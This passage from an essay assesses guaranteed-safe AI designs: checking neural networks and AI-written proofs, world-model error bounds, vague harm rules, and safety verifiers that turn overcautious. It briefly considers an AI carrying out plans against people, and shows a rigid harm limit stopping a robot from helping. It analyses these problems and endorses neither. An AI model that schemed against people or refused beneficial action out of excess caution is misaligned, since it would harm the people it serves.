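Worden also insists that the world model and the common-ground module must be conventional software, because no useful theory of a large neural network is possible. He compares such a network to a calculator that looks up every multiplication in a huge table of unknown origin. If that calculator gets 120 answers right, we have learned only about those 120. We trust an ordinary calculator because we have a short theory of how it multiplies, and a few tests are enough to support that theory. Worden argues that the only theory of a network is a list of billions of connection strengths, which we cannot use to prove anything about untested inputs.

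Taken literally, this is false. Suppose a very small network sets a robot's speed from two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1:

speed = 5 − max(0, 2a − b)

The quantity 2a − b is always between −1 and 2, so the speed is always between 3 and 5. This proves a bound on the speed for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a large literature on proving properties of networks. In larger networks, however, calculations like this one tend to give ranges too wide to be useful. They also require a property that someone can state in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, and no one can state "never gives harmful advice" that way.

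Tests can also support conclusions about untried cases. If a network passes 3,000 cases chosen at random, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases of the same kind. But the kind of cases may change once the network is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a driverless car might have an excellent record until other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

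Researchers have also found partial theories of how a network works. They discovered that Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours", which let them predict how its moves would change when they edited its internal board. This theory is far shorter than a list of the network's connections, but it is incomplete and doesn't guarantee that every move will be legal.

Worden's premise is defensible if it means that nobody yet has a theory of a large language model good enough to guarantee its behaviour in every situation. This is a good reason to put a check around the model, but not a reason to exclude neural networks from the check. A device is trustworthy in Worden's sense if there is a simple theory of how it works, and explicit rules don't ensure that there is one. Worden's own example of an untrustworthy device, the multiplication table, is conventional software. Cyc was also made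 of explicit rules, but it had so many that it would be very hard to predict as a whole.

Another of Worden's proposals, "Engineer AI", depends less on this premise. The AI would design a device, such as a program, and write a proof that the device is safe. A simple conventional program would then check the proof, so it wouldn't matter that a neural network had written it. Worden asked several online AI services for a program to calculate the area of a circle from three points where it crosses the axes, with an explanation of why the program was correct. Most got it right, but some programs were wrong and some explanations didn't match the programs. A proof checker would catch such errors in a formal proof, but not false assumptions about the world.

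### Wrong models and vague rules

All these designs depend on the accuracy of their predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Designers can reduce the risk by approving only short periods of operation and watching for signs that the model is wrong. But calculating the bound requires knowing ε, which is hard to estimate for situations that have never occurred.

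They also argue that an AI could carry out complicated plans against people only if the world were predictable, in which case people could build an accurate world model too. This is somewhat persuasive for deliberate takeovers, but not for accidents, since a robot can knock a pan off the stove without an accurate plan. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. That is a real advantage, although the assumptions may still be false.

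Harm is also hard to define. If a specification only counts broken glasses, a robot could meet it by never bringing anyone a drink. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow rules that people can state exactly, or with rules for the whole system. For example, it is easier to require that a car doesn't hit anything than to define what every object looks like to its camera. Such rules guarantee only what they mention, so a robot that never collides with anyone might still give a child the wrong medicine.

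Data cannot always determine what a rule means. "A glass has broken" and "the sensor has reported a broken glass" lead to the same predictions while the sensor works, so data from that period cannot make one meaning more probable than the other. Bengio and colleagues showed in 2024 that with a small enough α, the more cautious rule will very probably keep considering both meanings until the sensor first fails.

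### Unpredictable people and too much caution

To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what someone might do without assigning probabilities. The verifier must then show that the plan is safe in every case. For example, a robot carrying a hot pan might have to be safe whether the child stands still, steps left or steps right. This avoids assuming that people act sensibly, but a long enough list would rule out every route. If the child might run straight at the robot, the only safe plan may be not to carry the pan.

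Bengio and colleagues call the problem of limiting such overcaution unsolved, though they suggest that a human mentor could show the system safe actions. Refusing to act can also cause harm. Suppose covering a burning pan has a 2% chance of burning someone, and leaving it has a 50% chance. A fixed 1% limit on the chance of harm would stop the robot from covering the pan. The rule therefore needs to compare each action with the alternatives, including doing nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about driverless cars, which can't simply switch off their controllers in traffic. They recommend a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

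The working examples so far come from settings that people can describe well. Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving systems. Dalrymple and colleagues expect early successes in similarly narrow applications, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also list a household robot as a future use. Its world model would have to cover the layouts of different homes, and its specification would require that the residents come to no harm.
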